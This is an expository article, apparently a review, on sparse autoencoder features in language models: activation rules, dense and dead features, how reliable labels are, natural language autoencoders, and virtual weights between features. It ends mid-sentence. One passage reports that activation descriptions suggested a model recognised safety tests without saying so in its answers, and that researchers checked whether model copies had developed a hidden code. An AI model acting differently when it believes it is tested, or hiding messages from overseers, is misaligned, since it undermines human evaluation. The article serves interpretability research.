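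$$\mathrm{JumpReLU}_\theta(a) = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } a > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The activation jumps from 0 to just above $\theta$, so S never has an activation between 0 and 0.5.

TopK instead ranks the scores of all the features at a token and keeps only the $k$ highest, so whether a feature fires depends on the other features' scores. Suppose $k = 2$ and there are three features besides S. On the first token, they score 3.0, 2.1 and 0.2, so S comes third with 1.5 and does not fire. On the second, they score 0.3, 0.1 and −0.6, so S comes first with 0.4 and fires. This reverses the JumpReLU result, since S now fires only on the token that matches it less well.

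| Rule | Activation of S on the first token (score 1.5) | Activation of S on the second token (score 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| TopK, $k = 2$, rivals as above | 0 | 0.4 |

Some TopK autoencoders also apply ReLU to the features they keep. Huang, Jiang and colleagues point out in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) that when $k$ is large, the $k$-th highest score is often negative, in which case fewer than $k$ features fire.

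A variant called BatchTopK applies the limit on the number of active features to a whole batch of tokens during training. With $B$ tokens in the batch, it keeps the $Bk$ highest scores across the batch, so some tokens get more active features than others. Barez and colleagues explain that the finished autoencoder uses a fixed threshold instead, because otherwise a feature's activation would depend on which other texts were in the batch. That threshold is the same for every feature, whereas JumpReLU learns one for each. The forum post *Anthropic's JumpReLU training method is really good* counts this difference in favour of JumpReLU.

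### One number at one token in one layer

A feature can fire weakly or strongly. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly each neuron and each feature responded as Google's Gemma 2 2B processed news articles on four topics (world, sports, business and science). Some features fired on several topics but at clearly different strengths, which a count of active features would not show.

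To measure this, they used a score that is 0 if a unit has the same range of strengths for every topic and 1 if the ranges do not overlap. The average was 0.37 for the model's own neurons, 0.65 for features from a dictionary of about 16,000, and 0.71 for features from one of about 65,000. They gave a score of 1 to any unit that was active for only one topic, so part of the increase may come from features that were inactive for the other three topics.

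These strengths have no natural unit. In the smaller dictionary, one feature had activations between about 400 and 560 on the news articles, while another stayed between about 15 and 45. This doesn't mean that the first feature's property was more than ten times as prominent. If we multiply the encoder vector and threshold of S by ten and divide its decoder vector by ten, S still fires on the same tokens and adds the same amount to the reconstruction, but its reported activation is 15 instead of 1.5. The usual convention that decoder vectors have length 1 fixes the scale. The activation then measures how much the feature adds to the reconstruction, but still not how clearly the text has the property. It makes more sense to compare an activation with the same feature's activations on other tokens.

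A feature also usually belongs to one layer. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2025) note in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* that researchers usually train a separate sparse autoencoder on each layer, so feature 332 in layer 12 is unrelated to feature 332 in layer 13. Lawson and colleagues instead trained a single autoencoder on the residual stream of all layers, which makes it possible to check whether the same feature fires at several depths. A cross-layer transcoder feature can write to several layers, but it still has only one activation per token.

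Each activation belongs to one token, but it can depend on earlier text because attention has already moved information from other tokens into the vector $x$. A feature that fires on "bank" may do so only because the word "river" came before it. Added context can also turn features off. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) reports that adding an adjective to a noun can turn off many features that were active on the noun alone. The adjective can change the whole activation vector, and therefore the score of every feature computed from it, so the features active on "red car" may not be the ones for "car" plus a few for "red".

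### Firing frequency and dead features

A feature's firing frequency, or density, is the share of tokens in a large sample on which it fires. The average frequency across a dictionary equals the average number of active features per token divided by the number of features. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Emotion Control in Text-to-Speech* (2026) uses a TopK dictionary of 4,096 features with 32 active per token, so the average feature fires on 0.78% of tokens.

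Individual features can fire much more or less often than average. In the text-to-speech dictionary, a feature that fired on 30% of tokens would use as much of the budget of 32 as 38 average features combined.

Dead features, at the other extreme, never or almost never fire. There is no standard cut-off. The text-to-speech paper counts a feature as dead if it doesn't fire in a million tokens, and found none by that test. Barez and colleagues give a frequency below 0.01% as an example, but say the cut-off should vary with the situation. In the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a 0.01% cut-off would count even the average feature as dead, since its frequency is about 0.0008%. A short test can also wrongly count features for rare subjects as dead. If a subject comes up once in ten million tokens, its feature probably won't fire in any given million.

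Some features die because their starting weights point to a region that the model's activations rarely reach. Others die early in training because the sparsity penalty is too strong or because other features already account for the common patterns. Larger dictionaries often have more dead features. When Huang and colleagues trained autoencoders on the 9-billion-weight version of Gemma 2, 76.4% of the features in a dictionary of 16,384 fired at least once, compared with 51.5% in a dictionary of 65,536. The larger dictionary was four times the size but had only about 2.7 times as many live features. They trained on only 10 million tokens, while Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion activation vectors, so longer training might have made some of the dead features fire.

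### Features that fire on much of all text

Some features fire on more than 10% of all tokens, and some on more than half. Researchers call them dense. They fit poorly with a method designed to find sparse features, and their top examples rarely share an obvious theme. Many researchers suspected that they were by-products of training, and some added penalties to get rid of them.

Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested this suspicion on Gemma 2 2B in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*. They took an autoencoder for the model's last layer, removed the directions of all its dense features from the model's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what was left. If training itself produced dense features, the new autoencoder should have learned many new ones, but it learned very few. As a control, they removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features instead, and dense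 features appeared much as before. The results were similar for two dictionary sizes. Dense features therefore seem to reflect something in the model's activations that is present for a large share of text.

Most of the densest features also come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. This makes sense if the model uses a quantity that can be positive or negative. A feature's activation is never negative, so the autoencoder needs one feature for positive values and another for negative values, and on many tokens one or the other will fire.

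Sun and colleagues identified several kinds of dense feature:

- Position features track how far a token is from the start of the sentence, the paragraph or the whole text. The ones for sentences and paragraphs occur mainly in the first ten layers.
- Meaningful-word features, in the early layers, respond differently to nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs than to words like "the" and "in".
- Context-binding features, in the middle layers, stay active over long stretches of text and follow its current topic.
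- Alphabet features raise or lower the chances of all next tokens that begin with a certain letter. They make up about 20% of the dense features in the last layer.
- A few features in the late layers track how uncertain the model's prediction is, that is, how widely it spreads its probabilities over possible next tokens.
- One pair in each layer mostly reproduces the direction along which the activations vary most, and has no obvious meaning.

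Some of these would fire so often because they carry information the model always needs. For instance, it needs a rough estimate of how far it is into a sentence to predict where the full stop comes.

The context-binding features are a bigger problem for the idea that a feature has one fixed meaning. In one text, the two members of a pair seemed to separate facts about a casino from a search for a buyer. In another, the same two features seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues strengthened one member or the other while the model was writing, then used a second language model to judge which member's examples the result resembled more. For the pairs that worked best, this comparison was inconclusive in 2% to 5% of cases when the examples came from the same text, but in 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. The researchers could not rule out that these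 features have a general meaning that is hard to put into words. If they have no general meaning, we learn little from seeing one fire unless we also know what the text is about.

Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense features, and they suspect that some are noisy mixtures of sparse ones. An earlier workshop version of their paper, *High Frequency Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, reported that autoencoders with different random starting weights find the same overall space of dense directions but divide it into different features. This is good evidence that the space is a property of the model, but not that each dense feature is. *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) studied a protein model and found almost no clearly interpretable features among those that fire often. Dense features probably carry real information, but researchers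 can't yet say what most of them represent.

### The Arabic-script feature

Researchers cannot tell from how often a feature fires whether it fires on the right tokens. They need a way to recognise the property it is thought to represent without using the feature itself. Bricken and colleagues had one for an Arabic-script feature in their one-layer language model. Arabic, Farsi and Urdu all use this script, and its characters occupy known ranges in Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number. The researchers could therefore score each token automatically by how much more likely it was in Arabic-script text than in the training data as a whole.

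Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature fired. The share was 25% among tokens where the feature was barely active and 98% among those with an activation above 5. Even a weak firing therefore makes Arabic script about 190 times as likely as its base rate ($0.25 / 0.0013 \approx 192$), although three out of four such tokens are something else. Strong firings matter more for the model's predictions, and most of the feature's total activation came from Arabic-script text.

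Bricken and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a feature can be reliable. A feature has high specificity if the property is usually present when the feature fires, and high sensitivity if the feature usually fires when the property is present:

$$\text{specificity} = P(\text{property} \mid \text{fires}), \qquad \text{sensitivity} = P(\text{fires} \mid \text{property}).$$

Elsewhere in machine learning, researchers usually call these measures precision and recall. In medicine, "specificity" means the share of healthy people who test negative. By that much less demanding definition, the Arabic-script feature would score above 99.9% instead of 81%, because almost all text is in other scripts and the feature rarely fires on it.

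The feature does less well on sensitivity. In random samples, it did not fire on five instances of the prefix "al-", the Arabic equivalent of "the", but another feature specific to Arabic script fired in exactly those places. The model's tokenizer also splits many Arabic characters into two tokens, and the main feature typically fires only on the second, while a third feature fires on the first. A researcher who watched only the main feature might conclude that the model had stopped representing Arabic script halfway through a word, when other features were firing on the tokens it missed.

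To measure specificity and sensitivity together, Bricken and colleagues calculated the correlation between the feature's activation and the automatic script score over 40 million tokens. It was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match. No single neuron came close to matching the feature. The neuron with the most similar activity responded to a mixture of non-English languages, of which Arabic was only a small part. In a second model, trained from a different random start, the researchers found a feature whose activations had a correlation of 0.91 with those of the first feature.

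The researchers chose this feature partly because Arabic script is easy to recognise automatically, and they acknowledge that they could not write a similar test for, say, text about fantasy games. Even a good test can miss examples. For a feature that fires on DNA sequences, the correlation with the test was 0.8, but some of the disagreement arose because the test missed sequences containing spaces or punctuation, which the feature recognised.

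### How reliably features fire

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) used a test that works even for features that no simple rule describes. For each feature, they collected 15 short passages on which it fired and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write 10 more of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new passages on which it fires. The test doesn't require a written description of the feature, so a bad description can't distort the result.

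They applied this to a dictionary of about a million features for Gemma 2 2B. Most features did well, but of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 on an automatic test of interpretability, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. A researcher who looked only at passages where these features fired would have seen a clear theme, but not how often the features missed it.

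Most of the new passages on which a feature failed to fire were evidently similar enough to its genuine examples that it should have fired. Tian and colleagues asked people to compare 62 of these passages with genuine examples for the feature, without telling them which kind of passage they were judging. The judges rated 79% of them as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83% of passages on which the feature had fired. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated.

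Bigger dictionaries had lower average sensitivity, between 0.85 and 0.87 for those of about a million features, compared with between 0.92 and 0.94 for those of about 65,000. One known cause is that a specific feature can fire in place of a general one. For example, a mathematics feature may not fire on a passage about algebra because an algebra feature fires instead, which lets the autoencoder use one fewer active feature. The averages exclude features that fired on fewer than 15 passages in 2 million tokens, and those that often stopped firing when Tian and colleagues shortened the passage. These filters removed 79% of the features sampled from the million-feature dictionaries, and they may have favoured simple features that respond to a few nearby words.

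Huang and colleagues looked at a cause specific to TopK. Using the small model GPT-2, they recorded which features were active on a text and checked whether the same features were still active on a paraphrase. They classed features as common if they fired on at least half of the sample and rare if they fired on between 0.5% and 5%. When they raised the dictionary size from 3,072 to 12,288 and $k$ from 32 to 128, sensitivity fell from 0.650 to 0.585 for rare features but stayed above 0.95 for common ones.

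Varying $k$ and the dictionary size separately showed that $k$ was responsible. The average sensitivity of rare features fell from 0.645 at $k = 32$ to 0.497 at $k = 128$, but hardly changed with dictionary size. A larger $k$ allows features with lower scores to fire, and many features near the cut-off have almost the same score. One feature ranked 128th, inside the cut-off by a margin of 0.022, but dropped to 155th on a paraphrase and stopped firing. Overall, 94.1% of the features closest to the cut-off stopped firing on the paraphrase, compared with 0.6% of those furthest from it. The size of the problem depends on the model, since rare features in a similar test on a Qwen model had a sensitivity of 0.93 or higher.

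Tian and colleagues found the opposite trend, that average sensitivity is higher in dictionaries that allow more active features. The two results can both be right, because Tian and colleagues mainly studied JumpReLU autoencoders and averaged over all features that passed their filters, whereas Huang and colleagues' result concerns rare features under TopK. The paraphrase test also averaged the activation vectors over each text of up to 64 tokens, although the autoencoders had learned their features from single tokens, so its results may not carry over exactly to firing on individual words.

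Higher sensitivity also tends to lower specificity. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) tests autoencoders on artificial activations that researchers built from known features. Letting more features fire made the autoencoders miss fewer true cases but raise more false alarms. The benchmark reports an F1 score, which combines precision and recall and equals 1 only when both are perfect. The best autoencoder reached about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained on the correct answers reached 0.97 on the most frequent features, so the activations contained information that the autoencoders failed to extract. A firing is therefore imperfect evidence that its feature is present, even when the activations are made entirely of sparse features.

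### Averaging over a conversational turn

Activations at single tokens quickly become too numerous to read. If 50 features are active on each token, a 500-token reply produces 25,000 activations. Many of them concern syntax or the choice of a particular word, but a researcher may want to know whether the reply as a whole is evasive or mistaken. *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes the standard method for often recovering only noisy or very local concepts.

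In June 2026, Anthropic described an alternative from its fellowship programme. The researchers averaged the residual stream over all the tokens in each conversation turn (one message from the user or the assistant) and trained a sparse autoencoder on these averages. With the same setting of 50 active features, the 500-token reply has 50 activations in total.

Checking whether a feature fires on the average vector of a turn is different from checking whether it fires on each token. S's score on the average vector equals the average of its scores on the separate tokens, but the threshold applies only once, to that average. If the scores on three tokens are 1.5, 0.4 and −0.7, their average is 0.4, so S does not fire on the average even though it fired on the first token. If the turn contains only the first two tokens, the average is 0.95, and S fires on the average even though it did not fire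 on the second token. Averaging can therefore hide a feature that responds briefly to one word, but it may also make a property that is faintly present throughout a turn clearer, because the differences between tokens average out.

The turn-averaged autoencoder also learns features of its own. In one example, a user asked for the highest number below 100 that does not contain a 9, and the assistant answered 95 instead of 88. The most active features of an ordinary autoencoder concerned digits, arithmetic and number systems, while the most active turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

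The researchers compared the two kinds of feature on the open model Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge. Given the active features, the judge picked the right turn out of ten 95% of the time with token features and 74% with turn-averaged ones. Token features often indicate particular words in the turn, which makes the turn easy to identify. Asked which set of features described the turn more completely, the judge chose the turn-averaged ones 77% of the time.

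## How researchers decide what a firing feature stands for

An extraction tool gives each feature an index number but no name. When researchers report that a feature for wrong answers to number puzzles fired, they measured the firing, but a person or a language model inferred the description from where the feature fires and which words it makes more likely.

### The evidence on a feature page

Interpretability groups often publish a page for each feature with evidence of what it stands for. Researchers usually look first at the text on which the feature is most active. They search a large collection of documents for the passages with the highest activations and display them with the active tokens highlighted. If the top passages all concern cafés, and the highlights fall on "espresso" and "latte", the feature probably has something to do with coffee.

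The passages that activate a feature most strongly show only the top of its range, so the pages that Ameisen and colleagues published for their transcoders also include passages with activations spread between the maximum and zero. If a feature's strongest examples are about coffee but the weaker ones mention tea and cocoa, "hot drinks" may be a better name than "coffee". If the weaker ones have nothing to do with drinks, the feature may have several meanings.

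The next piece of evidence is a list of tokens that the feature directly promotes or suppresses. At the end of its calculation, a language model gives each possible next token $t$ a score, called a logit, by taking the inner product of the residual stream with a vector $u_t$ for that token. A feature with decoder vector $d_i$ adds a multiple of $d_i$ to the stream, so

$$u_t^\top d_i$$

measures how much it raises or lowers the score of token $t$ per unit of activation, if we leave out normalisation. This list is usually more informative for features in later layers. Features in early layers have much of their effect through the layers in between, which the formula ignores.

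Researchers can also look at a feature's neighbours, the features whose vectors point in the most similar directions. If a coffee feature has ten neighbours that also respond to coffee, the name "coffee" is probably too broad for any of them.

The website Neuronpedia has a page for feature 1504 in a dictionary of 24,576 features for the small language model GPT-2. The page gives two automatic labels, "words related to the Arabic language" from GPT-3.5 Turbo and "references to the Arabic language" from GPT-4o mini. The feature most strongly promotes the token "Arabic" (3.72), followed by "Arab" (2.28) and "Hebrew" (2.17), with "Persian", "Hindi" and "Quran" further down. The tokens it suppresses, such as "vant", "Vick" and "Fed", are probably not meaningful, because they have no common theme and their scores reach only −0.69. The feature fires on 0.014% of tokens, which would be about 440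 of the 3.1 million tokens in the page's sample.

The page's technical details show that this autoencoder reads the residual stream before the first layer has added anything, so the feature can depend only on the token itself and its position. It cannot distinguish a sentence about the Arabic language from one about Arabic coffee, so the label "references to the Arabic language" is slightly too specific. The feature also may not fire on "Hebrew", even though that word is among the tokens it promotes. GPT-2 uses the same vectors to look up tokens and to score them, so a feature that responds to "Arabic" will tend to promote tokens with similar vectors.

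### Input, output and abstract features

Feature 1504 is an input feature, which means it responds to a specific token or a group of closely related tokens. Ameisen and colleagues found such features mainly in early layers. *Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity* examines features that respond to only one word and its variants. Among 3.5 million features from five models, these were concentrated in layer 0. In that layer, they were about 46 times as common in one family of JumpReLU autoencoders as in a family of TopK autoencoders, so the number a researcher finds depends heavily on the extraction tool.

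Output features promote specific tokens and are common in late layers. The passages that activate them most strongly can look unrelated, because the similarity is in the word that comes next. In October 2025, Anthropic reported a "say smile" feature that is active on tokens often followed by "smile". For such a feature, the list of tokens it promotes is better evidence of what it stands for than the words it is active on.

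The features between these two kinds, mostly in the middle layers, are harder to label. Anthropic found one in Claude 3.5 Haiku that fires on descriptions of eyes in several languages, the eyes of a face made of typed characters, and the eyes in SVG code, which describes a picture as a set of shapes. No single token could explain this. The character @ activated the feature only after earlier lines had shown that the text was a drawing of a face. The feature stopped firing when the researchers moved the eyes above the rest of the face. A similar feature for mouths, in a newer model, fired on a dog's red collar in an SVG drawing, perhaps because a red rounded rectangle could easily be a mouth.

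Even a simple-looking output feature may be narrower than its label. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature that fired on all of them, as a true "say during" feature would. They found only features that fired on some of the prompts, and features from larger dictionaries tended to be more specific still. Some features also had extra meanings. One that they grouped under Michael Jordan was more active on the word "synergy".

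### Seven tests for a curve detector

In 2020, Olah and colleagues used seven tests to argue for the existence of curve detectors, giving far more evidence than a typical feature page contains. All seven tests can be used on other features too.

| Test | Result for curve detectors | Use in language models |
|---|---|---|
| Feature visualisation | Images generated to make the neuron fire strongly contain curves | Difficult, because text cannot change in tiny steps as pixels can |
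| Dataset examples | Photographs that make it fire strongly contain curves at the right angle | Standard |
| Synthetic examples | It responds as expected to drawn curves, and only weakly to straight lines and corners | Easy, since people or models can write test passages |
| Joint tuning | As a photograph rotates, one neuron stops firing and the next one starts | Possible for properties that vary step by step, such as numbers |
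| Implementation | The incoming weights form a procedure for finding curves | Possible once the connections between features are known |
| Use | Later neurons that use it detect circles, spirals and other curved shapes | Possible in the same way; promoted tokens are a simple version |
| Handwritten circuit | Weights set by hand produce similar neurons | Rarely practical |

The generated images are strong evidence because everything in them is there to make the neuron fire, so the curves must be causing it. Dataset photographs cannot show this, since curves may only appear alongside the real cause. The photographs are better for checking whether the neuron also responds to something else. Olah and colleagues concluded from all seven tests that curves cause the neurons to fire and that any other cause must be rare or weak, though they could not rule one out completely.

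Most labels for features in language models are based only on the dataset examples that activate the feature and the tokens it promotes. These labels are closer to a first guess than to the better-tested conclusion about curve detectors.

### Automatic labels and their scores

People cannot write labels for millions of features, so language models usually write them. The labelling model receives passages on which a feature is active and proposes a short description. Researchers test the description by giving it to a second language model, which uses it to predict where the feature fires in other passages. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes started from automatic labels but generally found human ones more reliable.

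In a study of how stable such tests are, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, compared four scores:

- Simulation: the scorer predicts the activation at every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual activations.
- Detection: the scorer separates passages on which the feature fires from passages on which it does not. Guessing gives 0.5.
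- Fuzzing: the scorer judges whether marked tokens within a passage fit the description. Guessing again gives 0.5.
- Purity: the scorer rates how well ordinary passages fit the description, and the score is high if the feature is most active on those that fit best.

They scored about 250 features at a time from two models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. On Pythia, average simulation scores ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text, and average detection scores ranged from 0.66 to 0.69. The labels were therefore useful on average but far from precise.

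The scores of individual features were much less stable than these averages. With a new random sample of passages from the same collection, the ten features with the best simulation scores overlapped with the previous ten no more than expected by chance. The same was true of detection and purity scores. For Pythia's simulation scores, the choice of sample accounted for 59% of the variation and the design of the autoencoder for less than 7%. Choosing the best-labelled features using a single sample is therefore partly random. Rewording a label usually had little effect on its simulation or detection score, but fuzzing scores were unreliable even when only the wording changed.

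High scores can also come from the way researchers construct the test. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied stored fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features. In passages where the feature fired, the software marked only its stronger activations, an average of 1.9 tokens. In the other passages, it marked an average of 3.6 randomly chosen tokens. Chen wrote a rule that counted the marks and did not use the label. Given the number of marks in the non-firing passages, the rule reached an accuracy of 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the labels. Without that number, it still reached 0.905.

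The simulation tests had a similar flaw. The software had cut each passage around the feature's strongest activation, which was on the middle token, the ninth of 17, in 91.3% of cases. Always predicting a firing on that token, again without using any label, gave an average correlation of 0.732 with the actual activations.

These results mean that a score of 0.84 is hard to interpret unless we know what a rule that ignores the label would get. They don't mean that the language models used the same shortcuts, and Chen found no sign that the models followed the number of marks. When Chen cut passages at random places instead, one scorer's predictions had a correlation of 0.331 with the actual activations of 49 features. With labels swapped between features, the correlation dropped to 0.013. The labels evidently contain information about where features fire, but less than the original scores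 suggest.

### How labels go wrong

A label based on the strongest examples may not fit weaker firings, as with the Arabic-script feature, whose weakest firings were mostly on other text. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses examples from the whole range instead. It sorts documents into bands by how active the feature is, including one band where it is inactive, and gives the labelling model ten documents from different bands. The scorer must then sort 50 documents into the right bands. A label that fits only the strongest examples would do badly on this test.

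Examples from real text can also fit two labels equally well. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds to adding a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues initially thought it represented sums ending in 5, because such numbers followed the tokens on which it fired. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but a feature for sums ending in 5 should also fire on 37 + 58. The researchers could settle the question by testing all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They could not list every case of refusal or sarcasm in the same way, and they expected mistakes to be more common there.

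Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, checked automatically generated labels for features in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels fitted well, such as "mentions of coffee and related terms" for a feature that was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. But a feature in a later layer, labelled "references to coffee", fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin". Another, labelled as representing the word "Morocco", also fired on "morsel" and "morals", which share the letters "mor". Presumably "coffee" and "Morocco" are common in ordinary text, so the examples that activated these features most strongly did not show that the features were responding to pieces of words.

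Other labels were wrong about the contexts in which a feature fires. A feature labeled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on "coffee" alone but fired on "cup of poison". Another, labeled as responding to discussions of climate change, was active on more than 96% of all tokens.

Ronge and colleagues also tested whether labels distinguish similar features. They took five coffee-related features from one layer and wrote a list of ten matching words or phrases for each, such as "WiFi" and "urban roast bar" for the feature about café culture. After adjusting for the features' different scales, they found that the intended feature was the most active of the five on only two of the five lists. Either the features differ in ways that the labels don't capture, or they hardly differ at all. Because the study uses selected examples, it can't show how common such errors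 are.

A label can also be right about a feature's theme but wrong about how widely it applies. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting text from one to the other changes every letter but not the words or their meaning. Karne took 300 sentences in English, Russian and both forms of Serbian, added paraphrases that native speakers checked, and ran everything through Google's Gemma 3 27B.

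The features responded to meaning to some extent. On average, 39% of the features active on either an English sentence or a Russian paraphrase of it were active on both, compared with 13% for unrelated sentences. Karne then selected features that fired on both versions of a sentence and had labels about content, such as "Olympic athletes" or "diseases and conditions". The table shows how often these features failed to fire on another version of the same sentence.

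| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

Part of the gap between Serbian and the other languages comes from how the features were selected, since every feature had already fired on an English and a Russian version of the sentence. The selection cannot explain the difference between Serbian's two alphabets, which grows from almost nothing in layer 16 to nine percentage points in layer 53. Karne suspects training data is the cause. Serbian makes up less than 0.3% of web pages in a large public collection, and most Serbian text online is in the Latin alphabet.

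Karne recorded only the features active on the last token of each sentence, so some features counted as missing may have fired earlier in the sentence. A more general feature may also have fired instead. Still, someone using the "diseases and conditions" feature to monitor a model could not tell from its label that it is less reliable in Serbian. In a manual check, the labels were largely accurate for the features' own top examples, so the usual way of checking labels would not have revealed the problem.

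### Describing activations without a dictionary

These labels describe individual dictionary entries, so a researcher still has to work out what a combination of active entries means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a newer method as a way to avoid this step. The technical paper, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), describes an autoencoder with text in the middle instead of a list of features.

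It consists of two modified copies of the language model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a single activation vector in place of a token and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, reads only these paragraphs and tries to rebuild the vector. If $h$ is the original vector, $\hat h$ the reconstruction and $\bar h$ the average activation vector, the researchers measure success by

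$$1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2},$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many activations. A score of 1 means perfect reconstruction, and 0 means no improvement on always guessing the average. Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor come close to $h$.

Without preparation, the verbaliser wrote nonsense, so the researchers first trained both copies on texts in which Claude Opus 4.5 described what a language model would need to consider to predict the next word of a passage. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Because the first training also taught the verbaliser to write plausible accounts of a model's processing, the plausibility of its output is weak evidence that the output is true.

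In one case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the message. The researchers therefore suspected faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

Claims about the input text are the easiest to check, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a substantial share were false. The verbaliser's description of a text about Korean historical records mentioned a specific chronicle that wasn't in the text. Descriptions were right about the general theme more often than about such details. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description made the reconstruction worse than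 deleting a false one did, but only on average, so deletion is a poor test of any single claim.

The researchers also checked whether the two copies had developed a private code that only looked like ordinary prose. If so, rewording a description should have ruined the reconstruction, but paraphrasing it, reordering its points or translating it into French made little difference. The descriptions also mostly agreed with the features of a sparse autoencoder, although their claims were often too specific to confirm from the features. To test whether the descriptions were connected to the model's behaviour, the researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse" in a description of a half-finished couplet and used the reconstructor to convert the edit into a change in the activations. The model then changed its rhyme to match "mouse" about half of the time.

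Claims about what the model has inferred are harder to verify. During some safety tests, the descriptions mentioned that the situation was a test even when the model's written answer did not. Nobody can directly observe whether the model had inferred this, so the researchers made the prompts of eleven tests more realistic. In every case, such descriptions became less common or stayed at the same level, as one would expect if they reflected something in the activations. Some of the differences were small enough to be chance.

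The method's developers ran these checks themselves, and the results support the method as a source of hypotheses more than as a measurement. The verbaliser is a large language model, so it may infer things that the activation does not contain. A sparse autoencoder is much less able to do this because each of its features is only a weighted sum with a threshold.

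## How the connections between features are computed

Researchers use the encoder and decoder vectors of extracted features to derive how strongly one feature acts on another. The network stores the weights of its own components, but neither it nor the dictionary stores a number for the connection between two features.

Suppose a transcoder feature S writes to the residual stream with its decoder vector $d_S$, and a feature T in a later layer reads the stream with its encoder vector $e_T$. If S fires with activation $f_S$ and we leave out layer normalisation, its contribution to T's score is

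$$f_S \times (d_S^\top e_T).$$

The part in brackets is the virtual weight from S to T. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) derived this formula for transcoders in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*. They emphasised that it separates the activation, which changes with every token, from the virtual weight, which stays the same for all inputs.

Let S be the feature from the earlier example, which fires at 1.5 on the first token and not at all on the second. Suppose S has the decoder vector (0, 2, 0) and T has the encoder vector (0, 0.5, 0.2). The virtual weight is $0 \times 0 + 2 \times 0.5 + 0 \times 0.2 = 1.0$. On the first token, S adds (0, 3, 0) to the stream, which adds 1.5 to T's score. If the rest of the stream and T's bias together contribute −0.2, the score is 1.3. On the second token, S contributes nothing, although the virtual weight is still 1.0.

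If S is a cross-layer transcoder feature, it has several decoder vectors, and T can read only what S has written before T's own layer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add up those decoder vectors first:

$$V_{ST} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_S \le \ell < \ell_T} d_S^{\,\ell}\Big)^{\!\top} e_T.$$

If S is in layer 3 and T in layer 7, the sum covers what S writes to layers 3, 4, 5 and 6.

Virtual weights depend on the arbitrary scale of activations. Rescaling S by a factor of ten, as in the earlier example, would lower the virtual weight from 1.0 to 0.1 without changing S's effect on T, so a connection with a small virtual weight can still be important.

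The same calculation connects features to tokens, and it produces the lists of promoted tokens on feature pages. To connect a feature to input tokens, Dunefsky and colleagues took the inner product of the feature's encoder vector with the starting vector of every token in the vocabulary. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, the highest scores went to "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish surnames. This let them guess what the feature responds to without running the model on any text.

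Experiments on single inputs cannot easily provide this kind of general information. Dunefsky and colleagues imagine an experiment showing that a feature for Polish surnames is important for activating a later feature. A researcher still would not know whether a feature for English surnames would activate the later feature equally well, or whether the Polish feature sometimes fires without activating it. Virtual weights help with the first question because the researcher can directly compare the weights from both surname features. They help less with the second because the later feature's score also depends on everything else in the residual stream.

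### Three routes from one feature to another

On a given text, S can influence T in three ways:

- Through the residual stream directly: S writes at a token, and T reads what S wrote at the same token.
- Through attention: one or more attention heads carry what S wrote to T, usually from an earlier token.
- Through other features: S helps to activate or suppress a feature in between, which then acts on T.

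The virtual weight covers only the direct route between two features. It has no term for attention, so it cannot measure how a feature on one word affects a feature on another.

Researchers can calculate something similar for a single head. If $W_{OV}$ stands for the weights that determine what the head moves, and $A$ is the proportion of its attention that T's token gives to S's token, the contribution is

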